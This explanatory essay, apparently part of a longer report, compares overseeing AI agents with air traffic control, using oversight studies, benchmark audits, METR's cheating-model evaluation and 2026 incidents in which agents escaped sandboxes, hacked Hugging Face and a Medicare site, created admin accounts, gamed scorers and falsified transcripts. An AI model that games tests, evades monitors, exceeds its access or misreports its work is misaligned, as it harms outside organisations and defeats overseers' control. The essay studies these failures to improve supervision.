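Long and colleagues then tested their tool, ParallelPilot, on 16 developers. Each developer did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it, in varied order to cancel out the effect of practice. With the tool, they completed tickets 63% faster and supervised one more agent at peak, on average. They also reported less effort tracking sessions and less switching between them, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. They did not feel significantly more in control of the agents, so it is unclear how well they could check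 the work.

For someone who usually runs three agents, one more would add at most a third to output if everything else stayed the same. Some of the 63% therefore probably came from the tool's other effects. Its planning screen reduces idle time and conflicting changes, and its dashboard makes it harder to miss a request, the failure that Cummings and Mitchell found most harmful. A log of each session helps a supervisor recall more quickly what an agent was doing. The trial did not test these parts separately, and its short tasks gave developers little time to tire or lose track of a large program.

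Companies report bigger gains. Long and colleagues cite claims by Cursor, which sells a coding tool, that parallel agents can double the number of changes a team merges each week and that one engineer with a fleet completed a migration that would have taken 18 months. Cursor has an interest in such results, and a migration consists largely of similar changes, which should suit a large fleet best. Another report they cite describes four agents finishing projects in half the time. By Amdahl's law, a twofold speedup from four agents means that about a third of the work had to be done one step at a time.

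Doubling the number of merged changes also doesn't mean that the supervisor handled twice as much work with the same care. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that a single request to its Claude model produces about 12 actions and 3,200 words. At a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading it all takes about 13 minutes. If each agent works unattended for 20 minutes, a supervisor who reads everything would have a fan-out of about 2.5. A supervisor who spends two minutes on a summary instead would have a fan-out of 11 with the same agents and tasks.

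The largest number of agents a supervisor has handled means little without knowing how the supervisor checked their work. The supervisor may have managed that many only by skipping the reading that would have caught mistakes.

Osmani limits how many agents he runs by how much work he can review. He decides how long a session will last before starting any agents. For a two-hour session with three agents, he gives each a task that it can finish in that time and that he can review in 30 minutes. Reviewing all three takes 90 minutes, or 75% of the session, which is slightly above the 70% level in the research on operators. That leaves half an hour for writing instructions and answering questions, which reviewing a fourth task of the same size would use up.

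Osmani usually handles at most three or four agents, and even within that limit, two working on unfamiliar design problems tire him more than four doing well-defined migrations. He reports that Simon Willison finds a similar number more tiring, and is worn out by 11 in the morning after starting four agents in parallel.

Osmani advises people to start with one agent fewer than feels right, and to notice when they become less confident in the work they accept. When that happens, he would first narrow each agent's task, and reduce the number of agents only if that isn't enough. A controller can't narrow an aircraft's task in the same way, because an aircraft can't stop halfway across a sector for the controller to check it.

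## What could measure an agent's work as separation measures safe flight

A supervisor who reads everything the agents produce can run only a few of them. Running more requires a quicker way to tell whether the work is going well. Controllers have one for their main duty, keeping aircraft safely apart, because they can check the distance between any two.

### What the separation minimum offers

The FAA set the minimum before any flight took off, so a controller in a busy hour never has to decide whether four miles might be enough. The minimum is larger for a light aircraft landing behind a heavy one, because of the turbulence in the heavy aircraft's wake. But the rules list such variations in advance, and none of them depends on who is flying or why. Two controllers looking at the same pair of aircraft will agree on whether they are too close.

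Machines measure separation. Radar data for British en route airspace arrive every six seconds, according to Keane and colleagues. An airliner at 480 knots travels 0.8 nautical miles in that time, so two flying head-on at that speed get 1.6 nautical miles closer between reports. Software can compare every pair of aircraft in the sector while the controller looks at something else.

Software can also predict separation. The simulated airspace that Keane and colleagues describe estimates an aircraft's future position from its last known one, its flight plan and its clearances. An airliner can't stop or turn on the spot, so a short forecast is usually good enough for a conflict alert to sound before separation is lost. Even if the warning fails, aircraft lose separation before they collide, and nobody is hurt when two pass four miles apart.

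Pilots have no reason to fool the radar, since they want to avoid other aircraft as much as the controller does. People who measure agents can't assume that agents won't fool the measure, because developers train models to score well.

### One bug fix and five measures

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, comes with a tool that draws diagrams of how a program is organised. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes programmers can add about what kind of value a variable holds. The user's code marked a value called "a" as text but left it empty by default, and the user wanted the diagram to show something like "a : String".

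Suppose a supervisor gives this complaint to an agent. The complaint is one of 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024 and developers widely used to compare models. OpenAI's audit of the set, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), uses it as an example.

Passing tests is an imperfect measure of an agent's work, because a correct fix can fail. In one task, the model sees the code and a complaint about its diagrams, but not the tests used to check its fix. The programmers who originally solved the problem added a function called get_annotation, and their tests load it by that name, which doesn't appear in the complaint. An agent that repaired the diagrams perfectly but gave its function another name would fail, because the test file would not load.

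OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One problem came from a change that had repaired three faults in a mathematical function, but its description covered only one. Models often repaired that fault and failed on the other two.

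OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so the whole set probably has a lower flaw rate. Still, the 82 flawed problems are 16% of all 500.

Some passing results were misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one, its written reasoning included details from the software's published release notes, which were apparently in its training data.

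OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. In 9.4% of the tasks, this was the flaw engineers named most often, while a review that relied more on AI agents found it in only 4.1%.

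A supervisor can write better tests for a program they know, but must first decide what a correct diagram looks like. The diagram could use "String", as the user wrote, or "str", Python's name for text, and it could also show that the value may be empty. After that, a test can check the answer after every future change with almost no effort. Tests resemble separation only where someone has already decided what counts as correct.

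One possible measure is how often an agent tries to exceed its permissions. The supervisor might let it change pylint's code and run its tests, and forbid everything else. Software can block and count each forbidden attempt as it happens. But an agent could attempt nothing forbidden and still draw the wrong diagram, and the count covers only what somebody thought to forbid.

**Money spent.** Each request to the model has a price, so a program can total and forecast the bill. If the limit is $20 and the agent has spent $5 in ten minutes, it will reach the limit in another 30 minutes at that rate. The forecast gives advance warning about the bill but not about the quality of the work. A $3 fix may be wrong, and an $18 fix may have cost more because the agent found a second fault.

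**Size of change.** Changing one label should take few edits, so a supervisor who sees 600 altered lines has good reason to check the work. But no single limit suits every task, because correctly renaming a widely used function may alter hundreds of lines, while a one-line edit can switch off a security check. Size is a better guide to how long a review will take than to whether the work is right.

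**Human acceptance** measures whether a person who reviews the new diagram and the code approves them. A reviewer can notice that the fix passes its tests but is not what the user wanted. However, the judgement usually comes after the work is done, and it depends on the reviewer.

| Measure | Fixed in advance? | Same limit for every case? | Can a machine check it throughout? | Does it warn before harm? | What it can miss |
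|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Yes | Nearly, with listed variations | Yes | Yes | Everything except the risk of collision |
| Tests passed | If somebody writes the tests first | No | Yes, each time they run | If they run before release | Whatever nobody thought to test |
| Permissions breached | Yes | Within one set of rules | Yes | If software blocks the attempt | A wrong fix made within the rules |
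| Money spent | Yes | No | Yes | Only of overspending | A cheap mistake |
| Size of change | Yes, but arbitrarily | No | Yes | Only of a long review | A small, harmful edit |
| Human acceptance | Rarely | No | No | If the agent waits for approval | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

An agent's permissions, its spending and the size of its work are as easy to measure as separation, because measuring them doesn't require knowing what the work is for. But keeping aircraft apart is the most important part of a controller's job, whereas agents can spend little and stay within their permissions without producing anything useful.

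### How specialists score agents

A supervisor could rely on the model's record instead of measuring each piece of work. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. If such estimates were dependable, a supervisor could keep agents to tasks well below the horizon and check their work less.

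In June, METR (2026) published its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the testing environment or using a method the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

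METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, which is more than a year of nonstop work.

That last range is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust.

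The counting rule also determines how the model ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a result of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR used other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond its rivals.

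Counting those tasks as failures may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of them honestly if it had found no shortcut. But a supervisor who asked for a working program and received a trick still doesn't have a working program. METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so a supervisor can't assume that the rate in METR's tests will apply elsewhere.

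METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. An air traffic controller can trust radar that shows fewer losses of separation, but a supervisor who sees fewer breaches each month can't easily tell whether the agents have improved or become better at hiding breaches.

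Research is harder to score than code because it has no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

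The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. A supervisor watching for crashes and stalled work would have seen little wrong. But one agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them. A simple program could have caught the extra length.

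The agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism as they worked. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human authors later found most serious, but listed them among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

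Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the agents' own AI reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper it was given, because it saw only bad ones. Similarly, a conflict alert that sounded constantly would catch every conflict without distinguishing safe flight from unsafe flight.

Two papers are a small sample, and the human judges knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own methods. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. The researchers had reasons for not using anonymous review, in which the judges don't know who wrote a paper. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Research supervisors therefore lack a dependable measure even for work by people.

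### What reviewers catch and miss

Human acceptance is the measure supervisors use most, so it matters how often people accept work that is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a web-browsing agent that keeps a written log of its steps, with screenshots.

In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, ten gave the wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Another participant, ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, though the cart contained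 two.

People also disagreed about what a right answer would be. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and participants who noticed wanted to handle this in different ways, such as using the average or the highest price. Others changed their goals once they saw what the agent had found. Air traffic controllers don't have this problem, because the required separation, whether three miles or five, doesn't change with anyone's preferences during a flight.

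In the second study, 12 people judged finished answers with the help of different summaries. They spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to those steps.

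The third study compared the old display with a new one that linked the checklist to the full log. Another 12 people each judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

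Reviewers took an average of 230 seconds to catch an error with the new display and 271 with the old one. Among reviewers who missed errors, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. These groups are too small to show how large the effects are in general, and the researchers had prepared the checklists by hand. But the study gives a clear reason not to judge a supervisor's display by speed or by its users' confidence.

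Developers who check code also take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on 17 experienced developers' accounts of how they oversaw agents in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent at work, and when they noticed trouble early, it was often because a run was taking unusually long. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary, so developers with longer tasks may behave differently.

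The developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished. One read and approved every line. Others skimmed the names of changed functions, or read the test results instead of the code. Some trusted the agent most with work they knew least about. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, although different models often make the same mistakes.

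The developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because an agent that repairs one fault may change code elsewhere.

One developer suggested that people could stop reading agents' code if they took full responsibility for the tests. OpenAI's experience shows how hard this would be. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the ones with bad tests, and many bad tests still got through.

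More warnings may not help much either. Long and colleagues, who built the ParallelPilot dashboard, cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitoring program explicitly warned developers, 56% still accepted the malicious code. A controller who gets a conflict alert knows what event it predicts and can check it on the display, but these developers had to work out for themselves whether the code was dangerous.

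### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Machines can check the separation between aircraft, but air traffic control examiners don't rely on that measure alone. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two of Project Bluebird's agents, neither of them a language model, on the project's version of the trainee controllers' course. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for the most efficient flight paths that meet the safety requirements.

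Each of the two agents handled three half-hour exercises that the developers had not seen. An instructor watched each exercise and wrote a report, and a separate assessor graded the agent on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. In the first round, in January 2025, seven of the eight grades were unsatisfactory. Both agents failed on safety, although neither let two aircraft lose separation. The assessor's comments on one of the agents, Hawk, list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

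Keeping separation means the distance between aircraft never falls below the minimum. Ensuring it means the controller's clearances would keep them apart without further instructions, whatever the wind and however slowly a pilot responds.

Suppose one airliner is flying level at 33,000 feet and another, on a crossing path, wants to climb from 29,000 to 37,000. A controller might calculate that the second will be well above the first before their paths cross, and clear it all the way up. But if the second is heavy, it may climb more slowly than expected, and the two could meet at the same height unless the controller steps in.

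The controller could instead clear the second airliner to 32,000 feet, wait until the aircraft have passed each other, and then clear it to 37,000. If its radio fails in the meantime, it will level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft. Both methods maintain separation on an ordinary day, but only this one ensures it.

The examiners had good reason to look at the method, because 90 minutes without a loss of separation is weak evidence of safety. A controller who lost separation once every 100 hours on average, which is far too often, would still get through 90 minutes without a loss about 98.5% of the time.

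The developers also used the human judgements to revise Hawk. After the first round, they changed it to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August 2025, Hawk's grades were satisfactory in everything except safety.

The instructors agreed with one another fairly well. At least seven of them independently graded each of 19 exercises, some performed by human trainees and some by the AI agents. Their agreement was 0.64, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement, and they were as consistent in grading the agents as the trainees. They had all taught the same course, with the same definition of safe controlling. Supervisors of AI agents have no such course, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study disagreed about how to price a trip to an aquarium.

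Flights and agents therefore differ less than the five-mile rule suggests, since assessing a controller also takes expert judgement. But experts can judge whether a controller has ensured separation only because everyone knows exactly which event must not happen. A supervisor of agents can apply the same standard wherever they can name such an event.

In the pylint example, the event might be a faulty version reaching users. If the agent works on a separate copy that only a person can release, the agent cannot release it overnight after the supervisor goes home. The arrangement ensures this in the controller's sense. If the agent can release new versions but has always asked first, the supervisor has kept faulty versions from users so far but has not ensured that this will continue.

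A good record is weak evidence here, as it was for Falcon. An agent with a one in 500 chance of deleting the wrong file on each task would still get through 50 tasks without doing so about 90% of the time. A better question is what the agent could do if the supervisor stopped paying attention now. The supervisor can ask this before the agent starts and, if the limits on the agent hold, can often answer it without reading any code.

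An arrangement of this kind can't ensure that the agent chooses correctly between the labels "String" and "str". If the agent chooses wrongly, the mistake stays in the separate copy until somebody reviews it. The protection then depends on the reviewer, and in the third study reviewers accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

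## Whether an agent's reach can be bounded like a sector

A rule that only a person can release software protects users from an agent's mistakes as long as the agent can't get around it. Agents got around several such limits in 2026, and the companies running them sometimes took months to find out. Air traffic controllers also depend on a limit, the edge of their sector, which does more than mark where their job ends.

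### What a sector's edges do

Handovers at the sector's edge give the controller a complete list of the traffic. The list grows only as fast as other controllers can hand over aircraft, and a busy controller can refuse the next one. One controller or sector team is responsible for each aircraft, so everyone knows whom to call when something goes wrong.

An aircraft's speed limits how quickly a crew's mistake can affect other traffic. An airliner at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute. If its crew turn the wrong way in the middle of a sector 100 nautical miles across, they need more than six minutes to reach the edge, and the controller can see the turn within seconds. The airliner endangers only aircraft near its path, and it can't make copies of itself.

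A sector's boundary is a line on a map and can't physically stop an aircraft. It works because pilots respect it, radar reveals anyone who doesn't, and even a defiant pilot needs minutes to get anywhere. An agent may ignore its limits, may not show up on anyone's display when it does, and can move from one company's computers to another's in under a second, so its boundary has to block it from crossing.

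### What agents have instead

The closest equivalent to a sector's boundary is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The coding agent Claude Code normally works only on files in the folder where its user starts it. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules go further and give each agent its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud.

Permissions determine what an agent may do with the things it can reach. The O'Reilly writer who wants every copy of an agent to have its own identity also wants each copy's permissions limited to a single task. If a job needs three tables in a billing database, the agent should be able to read only those three, and only until the job ends. Some actions, such as writing to the financial ledger, should stay forbidden whatever other permissions the agent has. Like Cox, he would never give an agent more access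 than the person it works for has.

He insists that software outside the agent should enforce all this. An instruction to leave the ledger alone marks a limit, as a line on a map does, but doesn't enforce it. The agent may misread the instruction, lose it as its working text grows, or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Outside enforcement also has gaps. An agent can try different actions and learn from what the software blocks, and a rule such as "personal data must not leave the company" is hard to turn into an exact check.

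A budget caps the money, time or computation an agent can use. Like an aircraft's fuel, it limits how long a run can last but does not prevent any particular mistake along the way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents using an exceptionally large amount of reasoning drove the company's worst failure of the year. A lower cap might have ended some of those runs early.

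Supervisors also need a limit on how many further agents an agent can start, which controllers don't need because aircraft don't multiply. If each new agent starts three more, a supervisor who launches one agent has 40 after three rounds. The software that launches agents can cap the number, and if each copy needed its own identity, an unregistered copy could be denied access to every system. But a cap on new agents doesn't stop existing ones from finding each other.

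### Three failures in 2026

OpenAI's agents found each other while the company was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, which asks an agent to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox without internet access and meant to keep the agents apart, but the sandboxes shared an internal store from which agents could install software packages.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in that store asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the store. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, but the managers who later handled the security response never understood its significance.

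According to its technical report, OpenAI had another chance to stop it on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. Responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test that were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

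By the next day, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and downloaded four private collections of its code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, which grew out of a shared effort to fool the program that scored their test, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

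METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of the attack, and did not check OpenAI's separate account. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their more detailed counts are uncertain.

An air traffic controller who sees a stray aircraft normally knows at once whose it is, but Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to the detection. On 19 July, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems set off an investigation there. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own incident. The two companies had connected their incidents four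 days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Stopping the agents took longer still. OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down every version of the model family involved, then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* describes the second failure. OpenAI had an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, look for public figures on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the normal route didn't produce the data, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

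Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The break-in happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security staff searched back through old runs and had recorded it by 12 August, but the company waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went unnoticed for about 36 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts first and should have spoken up much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

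A better sandbox might not have prevented this, because an agent looking for public statistics needs to visit public websites. The boundary that failed belonged to Services Australia, which did not know that anyone was relying on it to contain an agent.

The third failure was Anthropic's. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Someone had misconfigured the test environment, which an outside company supplied. The earliest case dated from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and suspended its hacking tests the same day. It had identified all three cases by 24 July and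 told the organisations on 27 July. Two of the three had not noticed anything, according to The State of AI.

| Incident | Agents crossed the edge | Company running them made the connection | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 July | 20 July, after 12 days | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Medicare website | 19 June | By 12 August, within 54 days | A search of old runs |
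| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 24 July, after about three months for the earliest | A rival's disclosure |

The 12-day figure for Hugging Face makes OpenAI look better than it should, because other agents had already reached the internet in May. No company running the agents in these cases had an alarm that correctly identified the crossing when it happened. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, made the same complaint in a letter to Anthropic, saying that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught its three cases.

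### The reply that edges can be built

In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025), the journalist Timothy Lee argues that organisations don't have to give agents much power to begin with. He is responding to a warning from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that competition might force companies to cut back on checking AI decisions.

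Lee concedes that approving an agent's actions one at a time doesn't work. When Claude Code asked him for permission, he often didn't understand the request, and he soon gave it blanket approval for many common commands. He prefers the security principle of least privilege, which gives each worker only the access their job needs. Employers apply it loosely to people, because one person does many different tasks in a week, but they can apply it strictly to agents by making a fresh copy for each task, in a sandbox that holds only what the task requires. If the result is bad, the user deletes the copy and tries again.

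Work that leaves the sandbox then goes through checks that software companies already have. Tests run automatically, an experienced developer reviews the change, and the company releases it to perhaps one user in a hundred first. Lee sees the same pattern of proposal, review and execution in drug trials and factory construction. An agent might draw a perfect factory plan in five minutes, but building the factory still takes months, so a week of review adds little to the total time. He also expects banks and hospitals to keep reviewing whatever their rivals do, because a serious error would hurt them more than the delay.

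He doesn't think it matters very much that agents can deceive people, since organisations have long limited the damage that scheming employees can do. In a reply under the article, a reader objects that a sandbox holds only agents that can't hack their way out of it, and that human approval works only on agents that can't talk people into approving.

The reader's scenario happened about a year later, in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI hadn't decided to give those agents internet access, but they took it anyway. OpenAI's sandboxes also fell short of Lee's standard. Many of them used the same password for a shared store that didn't hide users' activity from one another. Strict least privilege would have given each agent its own password. After the incident, OpenAI removed the store from that research environment and at first cut off all outgoing network access.

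That does bound an agent's reach, but it also limits the work the agent can do. OpenAI had provided the store because agents needed software packages, and an agent that can reach nothing can't install anything or look anything up. The Medicare agent shows more clearly that withholding permissions has limits, since permission to read public websites is about the least anyone could grant a research assistant.

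Lee's claim about delay also depends on the work. Reviewing a factory plan adds relatively little delay because construction is slow, but an agent can send a message or change a live database in less time than it takes to review the action.

Yet most agents do stay inside their boundaries. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three cases in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000, and these were tests of hacking with the safeguards off. OpenAI has searched records of billions of runs and told more than 100 organisations about incidents. Even at ten incidents per organisation, 1,000 incidents in a billion runs would be one in a million.

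These rates are weak evidence of how agents behave when a boundary fails. Most of the 141,006 runs probably never had a way out, so they don't show that the agents would have declined to use one. Even a small rate produces many cases when companies run billions of agents. The counts also include only the cases found afterwards, through a search few companies could afford. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, according to Information Age.

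### Faults of the setup and faults of the model

If people carelessly left the agent with access it shouldn't have had, removing that access solves the problem. If the agent used access it knew it shouldn't use, or bypassed an access control, the next setup will have the same problem. Investigators can tell these cases apart by testing the same model in a sound environment, or a different model in the faulty one.

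In the Hugging Face incident, some evidence points to the setup. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, apparently because some were impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that had no possible solution and no accepted way to give up kept widening their search. When OpenAI later tested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get, it found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also reports that the automatic reviewer it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both findings are OpenAI's own and concern products it sells.

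Other evidence points to the model as a cause. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents became more common over a training run that helped produce the main model involved, so the behaviour was increasing before anyone set up the July tests. METR also read transcripts in which agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. A badly configured sandbox cannot explain why agents would do something they had recognised as off limits.

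Anthropic's cases are harder to divide. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes the company's three incidents, in which the internet connection was a mistake, from tests by the British institute AISI, in which it was deliberate. Anthropic says its models took the real systems for parts of the exercise. If they did, they were like a pilot with the wrong chart. But Anthropic also told Congress that its Mythos 5 model had worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then convinced itself that they were simulated.

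An experiment could test that excuse by making the model's surroundings look more and more real. A confused model should stop once the signs that they are real are strong enough, while a model looking for an excuse to continue will keep finding one. Anthropic has since added a related pre-release test, a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge that can't be solved within the rules. Nothing in its earlier audits had suggested misbehaviour this serious.

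The Medicare case needs the simplest comparison. OpenAI could give one of its public models, with the usual safeguards on, the same research question and a copy of the website that refuses the request. If the public model reports that it couldn't get the figures, the missing safeguards were probably the main fault. If it also looks for another way in, customers' agents have the same tendency. This result would matter more to ordinary supervisors than those of the other comparisons, because their agents spend far more time looking things up than hacking.

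According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. These investigations depend on reliable records, but METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Faster than reading, but able to stop

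Air traffic control and agent supervision differ in timing as much as in space. A controller can clear an aircraft to a new altitude in a few seconds, and the aircraft then takes minutes to get there. But an agent's work usually takes longer to check than to do. At the writing and reading speeds that Long and colleagues cite, reading one hour of an agent's work would take three and a half to ten hours.

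The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One person reviewing them at ten seconds each, without a break, would need nearly five 40-hour weeks.

But a supervisor can pause an agent in the middle of a task, go home, and continue in the morning, while an aircraft in a holding pattern still burns fuel and needs separation from others. As long as nothing happens outside the sandbox in the meantime, the gap between writing and reading only delays the work.

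Supervisors can also copy an agent's surroundings, for example by having it do the whole job on a duplicate database before it touches the real one. Air traffic controllers can't send a passenger flight through a conflict as a trial.

Replaying the record is also useful. The three cases in Anthropic's review were recorded but went unnoticed for up to three months, and the company found them within about a day of starting to look. Running the agent again is less informative than reading what it did, because it may by chance take a different path the second time.

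Once an aircraft lands, it is no longer a hazard in the sector, but pausing an agent does not disable the accounts it has created. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Whether these abilities make an agent easier to supervise than an aircraft depends on what the agent is doing. Suppose an agent has to rename a function that appears in 300 files, and it works in its own copy of the code under version control, which keeps every earlier state. It finishes in four minutes, while its supervisor is away, and gets the name wrong in a third of the files. The supervisor sees that the tests fail, restores the earlier state with one command, corrects the instructions and starts the agent again. The agent worked faster than anyone could read, but this did no harm because the supervisor undid the mistake before it reached any user.

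A controller who discovers a bad clearance has no such command and can only issue a better clearance for wherever the aircraft is by then. If two aircraft are already converging, there may be time for only one attempt. For work like the renaming, agents are easier to supervise than aircraft even if they are much less reliable than pilots.

Now suppose the agent is emailing 4,000 customers about a refund and has put the wrong amount in the message. It sends 50 emails a second. The supervisor opens the first one, takes 30 seconds to read it and notice the error, and stops the agent at once. By then 1,500 customers have been promised the wrong sum. The supervisor can send them a correction but can't take back the original emails.

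The separation minimum gives a controller a margin between a mistake and a collision, but an agent sending email has no such margin because the first wrong message already does harm.

The company can create one by changing what the agent is able to do. If the agent can only place its messages in a queue, and separate software sends them after a person agrees, the 4,000 emails are drafts, which are as easy to throw away as code. The software can then send 40 and wait an hour for complaints before sending the rest, much like the gradual releases Lee describes. Delaying every small step would be intolerable, and a supervisor with dozens of queues would soon be approving them with little scrutiny, as Lee did with his commands. So it makes sense to reserve the queue for actions that nobody can undo.

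Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on preparation. A deleted table can be restored only if there is a recent backup that the agent can't reach. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords within days, but that didn't undo the agents' earlier download of four collections of private code.

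## What happened when the pilot or driver was removed

AI agents differ from airliners in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters most. Delivery drones and driverless cars are a cleaner test because they are still vehicles, and the main difference is that they have no pilot or driver on board. Regulators and companies had to replace what that person did, and they did so differently in the air and on the road.

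### Drones that share their plans

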